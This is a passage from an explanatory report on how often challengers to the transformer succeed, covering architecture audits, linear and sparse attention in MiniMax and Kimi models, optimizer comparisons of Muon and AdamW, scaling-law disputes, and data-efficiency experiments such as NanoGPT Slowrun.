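They add that a ranking by loss would have put both designs close to the baseline. That is a slight overstatement. If about 1.7 of the loss is irreducible, as some estimates for web text suggest, Sigmoid Attention had 7% more reducible error than the baseline. A difference of only 5% was enough to make Chen and colleagues' growing transformer stand out, so a careful reader of the loss would have judged Sigmoid Attention to be worse. But nobody would have predicted a 16-point drop in accuracy from the loss alone. A third design lost about as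 much accuracy as SSMax, but its loss was 13% higher, so a given increase in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in accuracy. A challenger that changes how attention works should therefore be judged on task scores as well as loss.

### Failed changes that large laboratories use

Zhao and colleagues chose their 19 changes by hand to cover different parts of the transformer, so their finding that "most do not transfer" describes that list, not every change ever proposed. They used one English dataset and texts of only 1,024 tokens. They also did no tuning for individual methods, arguing that it would make the comparison less controlled. Narang and colleagues had defended the same choice by arguing that a truly useful change should work under ordinary settings. This is reasonable advice for an engineer deciding what to adopt, but it is less suited to forecasting, because a laboratory that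 believes in a challenger will tune it. The growing advantage of Chen and colleagues' boundary operator appeared only after such tuning.

The results for two methods from large laboratories are the hardest to reconcile with the audit. Both methods alter the residual connections, which carry the main signal through the layers.

The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot developed *attention residuals*, which vary how much each layer takes from every earlier layer. The usual design simply adds everything up. In Zhao and colleagues' test, attention residuals lowered accuracy by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 points at 3 billion. Moonshot nevertheless built them into Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it released in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the company's technical report describes a small but consistent improvement in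 loss and task scores, with about a 4% increase in training cost.

*Hyper-connections* widen the main signal into several parallel streams and mix the streams between layers. Zhao and colleagues' version lost 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down during training at 3 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, describes the same trouble: plain hyper-connections often became unstable when the team stacked many layers. Between layers l and l+1, the streams X change according to

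X_{l+1} = B_l·X_l + C_l·F_l(A_l·X_l)

Here F_l is the layer itself, A_l combines the streams into its input, C_l distributes its output among the streams, and B_l mixes the streams. The B matrices multiply together across dozens of layers, and if they enlarge the signal even slightly, it can explode. DeepSeek required every entry of B_l to be zero or more and every row and column to add up to one. Such a matrix can only average the streams, and the same is true of any product of such matrices, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal at any depth. DeepSeek used hyper-connections with this constraint in its largest model. Raschka notes that GLM-5.3-Flash, another open model, also has hyper-connections.

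Hyper-connections and attention residuals are both used in some form in leading open models, although they were among the five changes that did significantly worse than the baseline even after correction. The small-scale failure of hyper-connections exposed a real defect that another team had to repair. Zhao and colleagues had also tested a simplified version with two streams. They write that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections, but DeepSeek lists them as new in V4. There is no such explanation yet for why attention residuals did poorly in the small-scale test but are used in Kimi K3. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a version that groups layers into blocks to save memory, while Zhao and colleagues tested the version without blocks. Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model about a thousand times larger than the one they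 tested.

Adopting a component does not prove that it helps at full size. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous model, but that figure combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better data and training methods. Still, anyone who had dismissed both methods after the tests at 1 to 3 billion parameters would have been surprised to see both adopted within a year.

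### Challengers that replaced a core part

Some challengers have aimed higher than a component swap.

*Capsule networks* were a proposed successor to the standard image-recognition network of the 2010s. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google grouped a network's units into "capsules", each meant to represent an object or part together with its position and orientation. Capsules in one layer then voted on what the next layer should detect. The design did extremely well on small images of handwritten digits and clearly beat a conventional network when the digits overlapped. On small colour photographs it only matched what conventional networks had achieved years earlier. The voting took many rounds of computation, which ran slowly on available chips. Capsules never became competitive on large image collections, and none of the large models discussed here uses them.

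Most later challengers were designed to reduce the computation that attention requires. Because attention compares each new token with every earlier one, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A fixed-size memory, like the LSTM's running summary, avoids this.

*Retentive Network* (2023), whose subtitle calls the design "A Successor to Transformer", proposed RetNet, which has a memory in which older tokens fade at a fixed rate. The paper compares RetNet with transformers at 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and reports that RetNet starts to outperform them above about 2 billion. That claim rests on only three model sizes, and even at the largest, the two designs had comparable scores on downstream tasks. In late 2026, none of the large open models described below uses RetNet, although they do use fixed-size memories with more flexible ways of forgetting.

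*State-space models* arrived at a similar memory from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The best known is Mamba. Its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, reported in 2023 that a version with about 3 billion parameters beat transformers of its own size and matched transformers twice as large. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the memory update for its successor, Mamba-2, as

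H_t = a_t·H_{t−1} + b_t·u_tᵀ

The memory H is a grid of numbers, u_t is the information from token t, b_t sets where in the grid the model writes it, and a_t sets how much of the old memory remains. To produce an output, the model reads the grid with another vector, c_t. An earlier token i therefore contributes

(c_t·b_i) × a_{i+1} × a_{i+2} × … × a_t × u_i

The first factor measures how well the current query matches the place where the model wrote token i. The rest measures how much all the later tokens have faded it. All the earlier tokens share one grid, so the model cannot cleanly pull out a single one the way attention can.

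In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA trained Mamba models and a transformer, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The pure Mamba models kept up on many tasks but fell behind when they had to copy from the text or learn from examples in it. A Mamba hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks.

Mamba remains in use mainly in hybrids that combine it with attention. Tan and colleagues describe Jamba, which has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers; Zamba, which reuses a shared attention block throughout a Mamba network; and Falcon-H1, which runs both mechanisms in parallel within a layer. They also compiled 59 records of model releases from 14 families and found growing use of hybrids that alternate different kinds of layer. Among 11 high-performing open models, though, they found that direct retrieval of individual tokens still has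 a role. These records cover only models with published designs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about theirs.

### MiniMax goes back to full attention

*Linear attention*, which simplifies the attention formula, also uses a fixed-size memory. The Chinese company MiniMax made one of the largest early attempts to use it. Its models MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, each with 456 billion parameters, used linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. But M2, which it released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers.

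The reversal is unusually valuable evidence because the company explained it. Haohai Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team devised tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model. Numerical precision had also caused serious problems during reinforcement learning. The software for running linear attention was less mature, which made the promised savings hard to achieve.

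Neither Sun nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the later technical report, gives scores for the linear hybrid's failures. The report does give scores for another lower-compute alternative, sliding-window attention, in which some layers see only the most recent tokens, and these follow a similar pattern. The sliding-window hybrid and the full-attention model scored about the same on general knowledge (85.6 and 85.5) and mathematics (60.3 each). On a task that required finding common words in a 128,000-token text, the hybrid scored 72 and the full-attention model 90. The comparison puts the hybrid at a slight disadvantage, because MiniMax converted it from a model that had already learned to use full attention. Sun thinks that important attention patterns had formed early and that later training could hardly change them. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka adds that the software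 obstacles reflect current implementations, not permanent limits on attention that uses less compute.

MiniMax soon moved away from full attention. Its next model, M3, has about 428 billion parameters and uses *sparse attention*, in which a small selector picks blocks of earlier text and the model attends only to those. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a 109-billion-parameter test model matched full attention on most benchmarks, with 28.4 times less attention computation per token on texts of a million tokens. Some weakness in long-text retrieval remained. Sparse attention still keeps the earlier tokens available, so it is more a more efficient form of attention than a replacement for it.

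### Moonshot scales linear attention up

Moonshot considered the same question and made the opposite choice. *Kimi Linear*, its 2025 report on a 48-billion-parameter model, claims that a linear-attention hybrid beat full attention for the first time in fair comparisons, on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The company then scaled the design up almost sixtyfold in Kimi K3, where 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps all 69 and replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse-attention ones.

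A better memory may explain part of the difference. Early linear attention could add to its memory but not overwrite it, so old and new information piled up. Moonshot's version looks up what the memory already holds for a new token's key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. It also lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates. K3 also kept full attention in about one layer in four, compared with about one in eight for MiniMax. Outsiders can't tell which difference mattered most, because neither company has published a full-size test of the other's design.

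Other developers have followed Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests of Moonshot's memory against an earlier one in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, run before training an 80-billion-parameter model. With Moonshot's memory, loss was about 0.02 lower and mathematics scores were 2 to 6 points higher. These tests were small, but the component had already worked in a far larger model.

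Linear attention has gone from a promising idea to a reported failure to a main component of Moonshot's K3, one of the largest open models. Anyone who counted it as a failure in late 2025 would have been wrong. However, it still has not overtaken the leading paradigm. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed the best closed models at release, and K3 is still a language model that learns by predicting text and uses full attention in a quarter of its layers.

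### Counting the survivors

| Group | What counts as success | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer variants at 223 million parameters (Narang and colleagues) | Lower final loss than the baseline | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| Newer changes at 1.2 billion (Zhao and colleagues) | Accuracy gain larger than the noise | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| The same 19 changes | Gain survives correction for multiple tests | 2 of 19 | 11% |
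| The same 19 changes | Gain survives correction, and the model also trains at 3 billion | 1 of 19 | 5% |
| Capsules, RetNet, state-space models, linear attention | In use in large hybrid models in late 2026 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The same four challengers | Replaced the leading architecture | 0 of 4 | 0% |

Somewhere between 5% and 32% of component swaps hold up, depending mostly on how strict the test is. Using that range as the base rate for whole paradigms would be a mistake.

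How often small gains occur is poor evidence of how often large ones do. A swap succeeds if it makes a transformer slightly better. The gains in Zhao and colleagues' audit were about one point of accuracy, so most of the outcomes depended on noise and statistical correction. A new paradigm has to beat the transformer by enough to justify new software, new tuning and perhaps new chips. Few will manage that, but an advantage that large, like the transformer's over the LSTM, would not depend on a statistical correction.

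The test conditions also differ. Both audits tested each change inside an existing transformer, with settings that suited the unmodified model, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out state-space models and linear attention. A system that does not learn by predicting text could not be included in such a comparison.

The four larger challengers are a closer match, but they are too few and too famous to give a reliable success rate. If one in four such challengers eventually won, four failures in a row would still happen about a third of the time. Adding the transformer, which replaced the leading architecture for language, changes the record from 0 of 4 to 1 of 5. All of these challengers except capsules were built to predict text, so there is almost no record of how challengers that learn in a different way have fared. Other candidates, including some very data-efficient systems, have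 only run at small scale, so they count as neither successes nor failures.

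## Why small tests mislead in both directions

Many challengers have only small-scale results, which can make a weak idea look strong or a strong idea look weak. In the best-documented cases, the researchers measured the loss correctly, but their training settings suited one method, or one model size, better than another.

Even a slight handicap matters because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can be equivalent to a 40% change in compute, whether it came from a better design or a better learning rate.

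Poor settings can also distort the slope of a scaling curve. Settings that hurt small models most make the curve too steep, so the method seems to improve faster with scale than it does, while settings that hurt large models most flatten the curve and make a real advantage seem to fade.

### Weak baselines for new optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's parameters, or weights, during training. After each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each weight's effect on the loss. AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and another of its square, v. It then changes the weight w to

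w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

The learning rate η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks the weight slightly at every step, by an amount that depends on the setting λ.

Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a grid instead of a list of separate numbers. A few patterns of change tend to dominate the grid's gradient. Muon gives all the patterns about equal strength, so the layer also learns from the weaker ones.

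Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but few developers had switched by 2025. To find out why, Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

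Much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers came from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers took the learning rate for AdamW from GPT-3's training recipe, and changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer with a well-chosen learning rate could have looked twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

Giving two optimizers the same settings does not make a comparison fair. An optimizer called Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead, because researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as they do.

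Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They defined the speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's final loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer had used. No speed-up exceeded 1.4. The best optimizers, all of which treat weights as grids, had speed-ups of about 1.3 to 1.4 on the smaller models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average score on ten tasks was 66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW. Curves fitted to the results implied that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

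### Why Muon's advantage seemed to fade

Three months later, Qiu and colleagues reported that Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used the same model shapes as Wen and colleagues, but tuned each optimizer thoroughly only on the smallest model and used formulas to adjust the settings for the larger ones.

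The most likely explanation for the conflict involves weight decay. In the formula above, each step shrinks a weight by the fraction η·λ. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of this fraction halves each time a model's width doubles. (Width is how many numbers represent each token inside a layer.) With AdamW, the best learning rate also roughly halves, so a constant λ gives about the right decay. Muon's best learning rate stays the same for most layers, so a constant λ makes the decay too strong in wide models.

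As models grew, Wen and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate for Muon, but adjusted the weight decay λ and three other settings for AdamW. They kept Muon's λ fixed because, in their first tests on small models, one value had worked nearly as well as the best value for each size. Their largest model was three times as wide as their smallest, so Muon's decay could have been up to three times too strong under Qiu and colleagues' rule. A lower learning rate would have weakened the decay but also shrunk the useful part of each update.

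Qiu and colleagues tested this by applying the scaling rule that suits AdamW to Muon. Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1, close to the earlier result. They still call their explanation a hypothesis, because the two teams also used different text and batch sizes.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel whose authors include three of the original four, found supporting evidence and linked the fading gains to constant weight decay. Because transformers normalise their signals, doubling all the weights in a grid hardly changes the output, and only the grid's direction matters. The same update turns a large grid less than a small one, so weight decay affects learning indirectly, by controlling how large the weights become. The sequel's method, Hyperball, fixes the size of both the weights and the updates.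 At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster than AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training.

Results from larger models also contradict the forecast that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared the optimizers at NVIDIA on models of 8 to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. Moonshot used a version of Muon for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits Muon with faster and more stable training. These results don't establish that the gain is still 1.4 at that scale, but anyone who dismissed Muon in September 2025 would have been wrong within a year.

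### What counts as faster

The ranking of optimizers also depends on the batch size. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and found that the MARS optimizer did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but was one of the two best with batches of a million. MARS also beat Muon in their tests. Wen and colleagues found the opposite, and they attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with smaller batches.

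Small batches suit researchers with a few chips, but large developers use huge batches to spread the work over thousands of chips. Khona and colleagues tested batches of up to 100 million tokens and found that AdamW's performance deteriorated at that size, while Muon's and SOAP's did not. A university experiment with small batches may therefore underestimate how much Muon would help a large laboratory.

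Speed per token also differs from speed per hour, because Muon needs extra calculation at every step. In the small experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW led on language models with equal training time. The optimizer took more than half of Muon's running time in that implementation. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem in much larger models, of a kind commonly used to generate images. Muon's lead per step persisted from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but the extra calculation cancelled some or all of that lead when training was measured in hours. Better software can reduce this overhead, and Wen and colleagues cite estimates of under 10%.

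A lead in text prediction may not last through later training either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that when models were pretrained on enough text, those trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. The reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models, so a small, briefly trained model would not have shown it.

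### How to divide compute between model size and text

Misleading small experiments also affected how developers trained models in the leading paradigm. With a fixed compute budget, developers can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for making this trade-off. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a very different rule, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they built to test it.

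The Chinchilla scaling law splits the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, A/N^α is the error that comes from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the error that comes from having too little text. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP, so with a compute budget C, the amount of text is D = C/(6N). Putting that into the formula and choosing the N with the lowest loss gives

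N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the size of the model and the amount of training text should both grow with the square root of compute, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues found. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and be trained on 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated an exponent of about 0.73 for model size, which implies a model 5.4 times as large trained on only 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, the square-root rule gives about five times as much text as Kaplan's.

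Developers who followed the older rule built models that were too large for their data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and it beat DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers traced the disagreement to several choices that distort small models more than large ones. One was whether to count the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. These tables grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the square of the width, so they make up much of a tiny model but almost none of a huge one. Leaving them out understates the size of small models, which makes the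 best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

Another source of error was the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a large part of a short run, so small models need extra text to make up for it. This makes the amount of text needed seem to grow slowly with model size. Using the same training settings for models of different sizes added to the error.

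So for about two years, the leading approach performed below its potential. A challenger trained on more text per parameter could have appeared to beat the transformer even if its design was no better.

### The predicted limit on mixture-of-experts

A fixed amount of text also produced a misleading forecast about mixture-of-experts models. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 sub-networks, or experts, per layer and three methods of assigning tokens to them. Every model, whatever its size, trained on 130 billion tokens. The results roughly followed the formula

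log L = a·log N + b·log X + c·log N·log X + d

where N is the number of parameters that each token uses and X is the number of experts. (The final version also had a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts.) The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c·log N. In their fits b was negative, so experts reduced the loss, but c was positive, so the reduction shrank as models grew. It reached zero at N = 10^(−b/c), which was 937 billion parameters for the best assignment method and 85 and 83 billion for the other two.

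That limit is very sensitive to the fit. Rounding b and c to three decimal places moves one method's limit from 83 billion to about 215 billion.

The Chinchilla formula suggests why the benefit faded. Adding experts adds parameters, which mainly reduces the error from the model being too small. With the text fixed at 130 billion tokens, the error from having too little text stays roughly the same and becomes a larger share of the total as models grow, so extra experts help less. A model at the 937-billion limit would have trained on 0.14 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Clark and colleagues warned that the limits depended heavily on the amount of text and would probably rise with more of it.

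*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) removed two restrictions. It let the amount of text vary, and it split each expert into as many as 16 smaller ones, sending each token to proportionally more of them to keep the computation per token about the same. With both choices optimised, the estimated compute multiplier over an ordinary transformer grew with scale, from 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP to more than 40 at 10²⁵. The higher figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model trained had 3.7 billion parameters.

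They say that ordinary transformers would still win if both kinds of model had far too little text, and that this explains the earlier forecast. But their own fitted formulas do not show such a reversal. At 130 billion tokens, the formulas give an error from limited text of about 0.72 for mixture-of-experts and 1.04 for ordinary transformers, and that gap would remain however large the models became. The benefit shrank because the amount of text was fixed, but the forecast that it would vanish came from extending the shrinking trend far beyond the tested models.

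Leading open models now use many small experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion for each token, which passes through 8 of 384 experts. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters and 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Clark and colleagues had recommended using 64 or 128 experts and sending each token to just one.

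These models do not directly disprove the 937-billion limit, which applies only to the parameters each token uses. But K3 exceeds the limits for the two weaker methods. One of these methods, hash routing, assigns each token to an expert by a fixed rule and came last of the three in the 2022 comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* nevertheless reports that DeepSeek's largest model uses it in the first few layers.

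Some researchers now choose settings to suit the scale they care about, even when their experiments are much smaller. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes experiments of 10¹⁸ to 3×10²⁰ FLOP that used 288 experts, with 8 active, because that suits models of around 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers who do this accept that the design may look mediocre in the small experiments.

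### How small a reliable test can be

These cases might suggest that small experiments are useless. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that they work if researchers tune them far more thoroughly than usual. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. Only the number of randomly chosen settings they tried at each size made or broke the result:

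| Settings tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Visible, but predicts larger models poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need so many tries because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 72% chance of missing that range with the smaller model and a 27% chance with the larger one. Too little tuning thus makes small models look worse than they should, which can make a curve too steep.

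The extra tries take little computing time, because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip. Other choices mattered less, though lowering the learning rate towards the end of training made the predictions much more accurate. The way the team counted parameters made little difference, which suggests that tuning was a bigger problem than counting in the older disputes.

Large models can tolerate imperfect settings even though Muon's advantage vanished without careful adjustment, because the tolerance is measured against a generous margin of 0.1 bits per character. For tokens of four or five characters, that is roughly 0.3 in the usual loss per token. In one test of an 8-billion-parameter model, Muon with Hyperball beat AdamW by 0.04. Large models make it easier to get a decent result, but measuring a modest difference between two good methods still takes care.

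Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on an old dispute about where a transformer should normalise its signals. The original 2017 design normalised them after adding each layer's output to the main signal (post-norm). Later designs normalise the input to each layer instead (pre-norm). The field took almost three years to settle on pre-norm, and an influential 2019 study had found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data.

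The team trained 128 pre-norm models at each of three sizes, along with 511 post-norm models at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. Together these runs used about as much compute as a handful of runs at 1 billion parameters. Pre-norm improved faster with scale across the tested sizes, and post-norm was harder to tune at every size, even where it had more tries. The experiment gave the right answer, but the researchers already knew that answer, so a real forecast about an unfamiliar challenger would be a stronger test.

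The same case shows the danger of extrapolating. When the team let each design have its own irreducible error, the curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at scales beyond those they had tested. When they assumed a shared value, pre-norm stayed ahead. They also fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. Far from the data, the gap between two curves depends mostly on these estimates, so a crossover point calculated from them can be an accident of sampling.

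The approach also relies on the assumption that models trained on the same text to equal loss have equal abilities. That held for pre-norm and post-norm, but in Zhao and colleagues' audit, Sigmoid Attention's accuracy fell 16 points with a 2% increase in loss, so it isn't safe to assume this for designs that change how attention works.

### Checking a claimed small-scale win

1. Did the researchers try as many settings for the baseline as for the new method? If not, the gain will probably shrink when somebody does.
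2. Did they adjust the settings of each method as the models grew? If not, neither a growing advantage nor a fading one is good evidence.
3. Did larger models train on more text? A fixed amount can make a good design seem to stop helping.
4. Did they compare finished runs, with the batch sizes that large developers use?
5. Does the gain remain when they measure it in hours of computing, and after fine-tuning?
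6. Is the gain larger than the difference between repeated runs of the baseline?
7. Did a curve fitted to the smaller models correctly predict a larger one? Lourie and colleagues' laws held up when model size grew about eightfold, so a crossover far beyond that range is closer to a guess than a forecast.

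## Sample efficiency: learning more from less data

A new paradigm could also stand out by learning more than the leading one from the same text. Many researchers expect this, because people learn language from far fewer words than models do. Investors have funded a startup, Flapping Airplanes, mainly to work on sample efficiency.

### How far models are behind children

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to an estimate cited by Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. They write that a typical language model trains on a thousand to ten thousand times as much text. Some recent models use far more. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B, a small model, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly 270,000 times a 13-year-old's total, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

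The ratio exaggerates how badly models learn. Children also see, touch and talk with people who answer them, and evolution has shaped their brains. And models learn things no child knows, such as tax law and dozens of programming languages.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, reduces this mismatch by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. It tests mainly grammar and basic language understanding. The best entries in the first round were transformers with several recent refinements, and they beat Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried arranging the text from easy to hard, roughly as a child might meet it, but most gained little. On tests like these, transformers can do well with about as many words as a child encounters. The larger puzzle is how people acquire broad knowledge and reasoning from so few words.

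Developers have a more practical reason to care about sample efficiency, because their demand for text is outgrowing the supply. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year and the supply of web text by only 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text, so demand doubles every year. Developers can reuse text, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fade quickly. Four passes would cover two years of doubling demand.

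Developers can get more from the same text by using extra compute on ordinary transformers or by building a system that learns differently. Only gains from a different kind of learner are evidence of a challenger, because transformer developers can add compute themselves.

### Buying data efficiency with compute

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a transformer could do with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With ordinary training, the models soon stopped improving. With too many passes over the data or too many parameters, they began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

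The remedy was much stronger weight decay. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes tuned for each size, larger models improved steadily again, and their loss followed

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary training.

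An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, did better still. The team trained the models on the same text, but each had different random starting weights and saw the text in a different order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. The fitted curves implied a loss of 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

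Kim and colleagues converted these losses into a data multiplier, the amount of text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss divided by the amount the new method used. The loss of 3.17 corresponds to a multiplier of 5.17, but nobody has observed that figure because it is for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75.

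They repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves of loss against the amount of text. The exponents for all the methods lay between 0.23 and 0.24, and the estimated irreducible errors were also close. If both are equal, the data multiplier is the same at every scale:

(A_ordinary/A_new)^(1/α)

Here α is the shared exponent and the two A's are the coefficients. With α at about 0.235, a multiplier of 5.17 means that ordinary training has about 47% more reducible error than the ensemble, however much text there is. The ensemble improves only the coefficient, but that would still be valuable if it held for today's training sets, which are more than ten thousand times larger than the largest one in the experiment.

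An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but the extra compute need not be permanent. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an eight-model ensemble. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

### The tenfold gain in NanoGPT Slowrun

The company Q Labs turned the same question into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. One track has almost no limit on compute. On 19 March 2026, about three weeks after the contest opened, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of ten 1.8-billion-parameter models had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens.

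Each new model in the ensemble trained partly on the predictions of the one before it. Halfway through training, each model also began to *loop*, running ten of its 30 layers several times before continuing to the last five. Looping lets a model compute for longer without adding parameters it could use to memorise the text. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Q Labs, found that with ten passes over 100 million tokens, a model with loops needed 2.2 times less compute to reach the best loss of a well-tuned standard design.

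Q Labs' records include running times, so it is easy to estimate how much compute the gain required. A standard small model takes about 30 seconds to pass once through the 100 million tokens on a machine with eight H100 chips. The compute figures in the table are running times divided by those 30 seconds, and the data multipliers come from the contest's reference curve.

| Date in 2026 | Record | Loss | Data multiplier | Compute, relative to one ordinary pass |
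|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One 2.7-billion-parameter model | 3.402 | 3.9 | about 90 |
| 27 February | Ensemble of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2 | about 800 |
| 19 March | Ensemble of ten looped models | 3.045 | 10.1 | about 10,000 |
| 23 April | Larger ensemble, further changes | 3.001 | 12.1 | about 33,000 |

An ordinary run on a billion tokens would take about ten of those 30-second passes, so the March ensemble used roughly a thousand times as much compute as the training it matched. At the contest's prices, the ensemble would cost about $1,350 and the ordinary run a little over $1. Across the table, each tenfold increase in compute came with only about a 1.6-fold increase in the data multiplier, even though the methods were also improving. A developer with fresh text would do much better to train on it.

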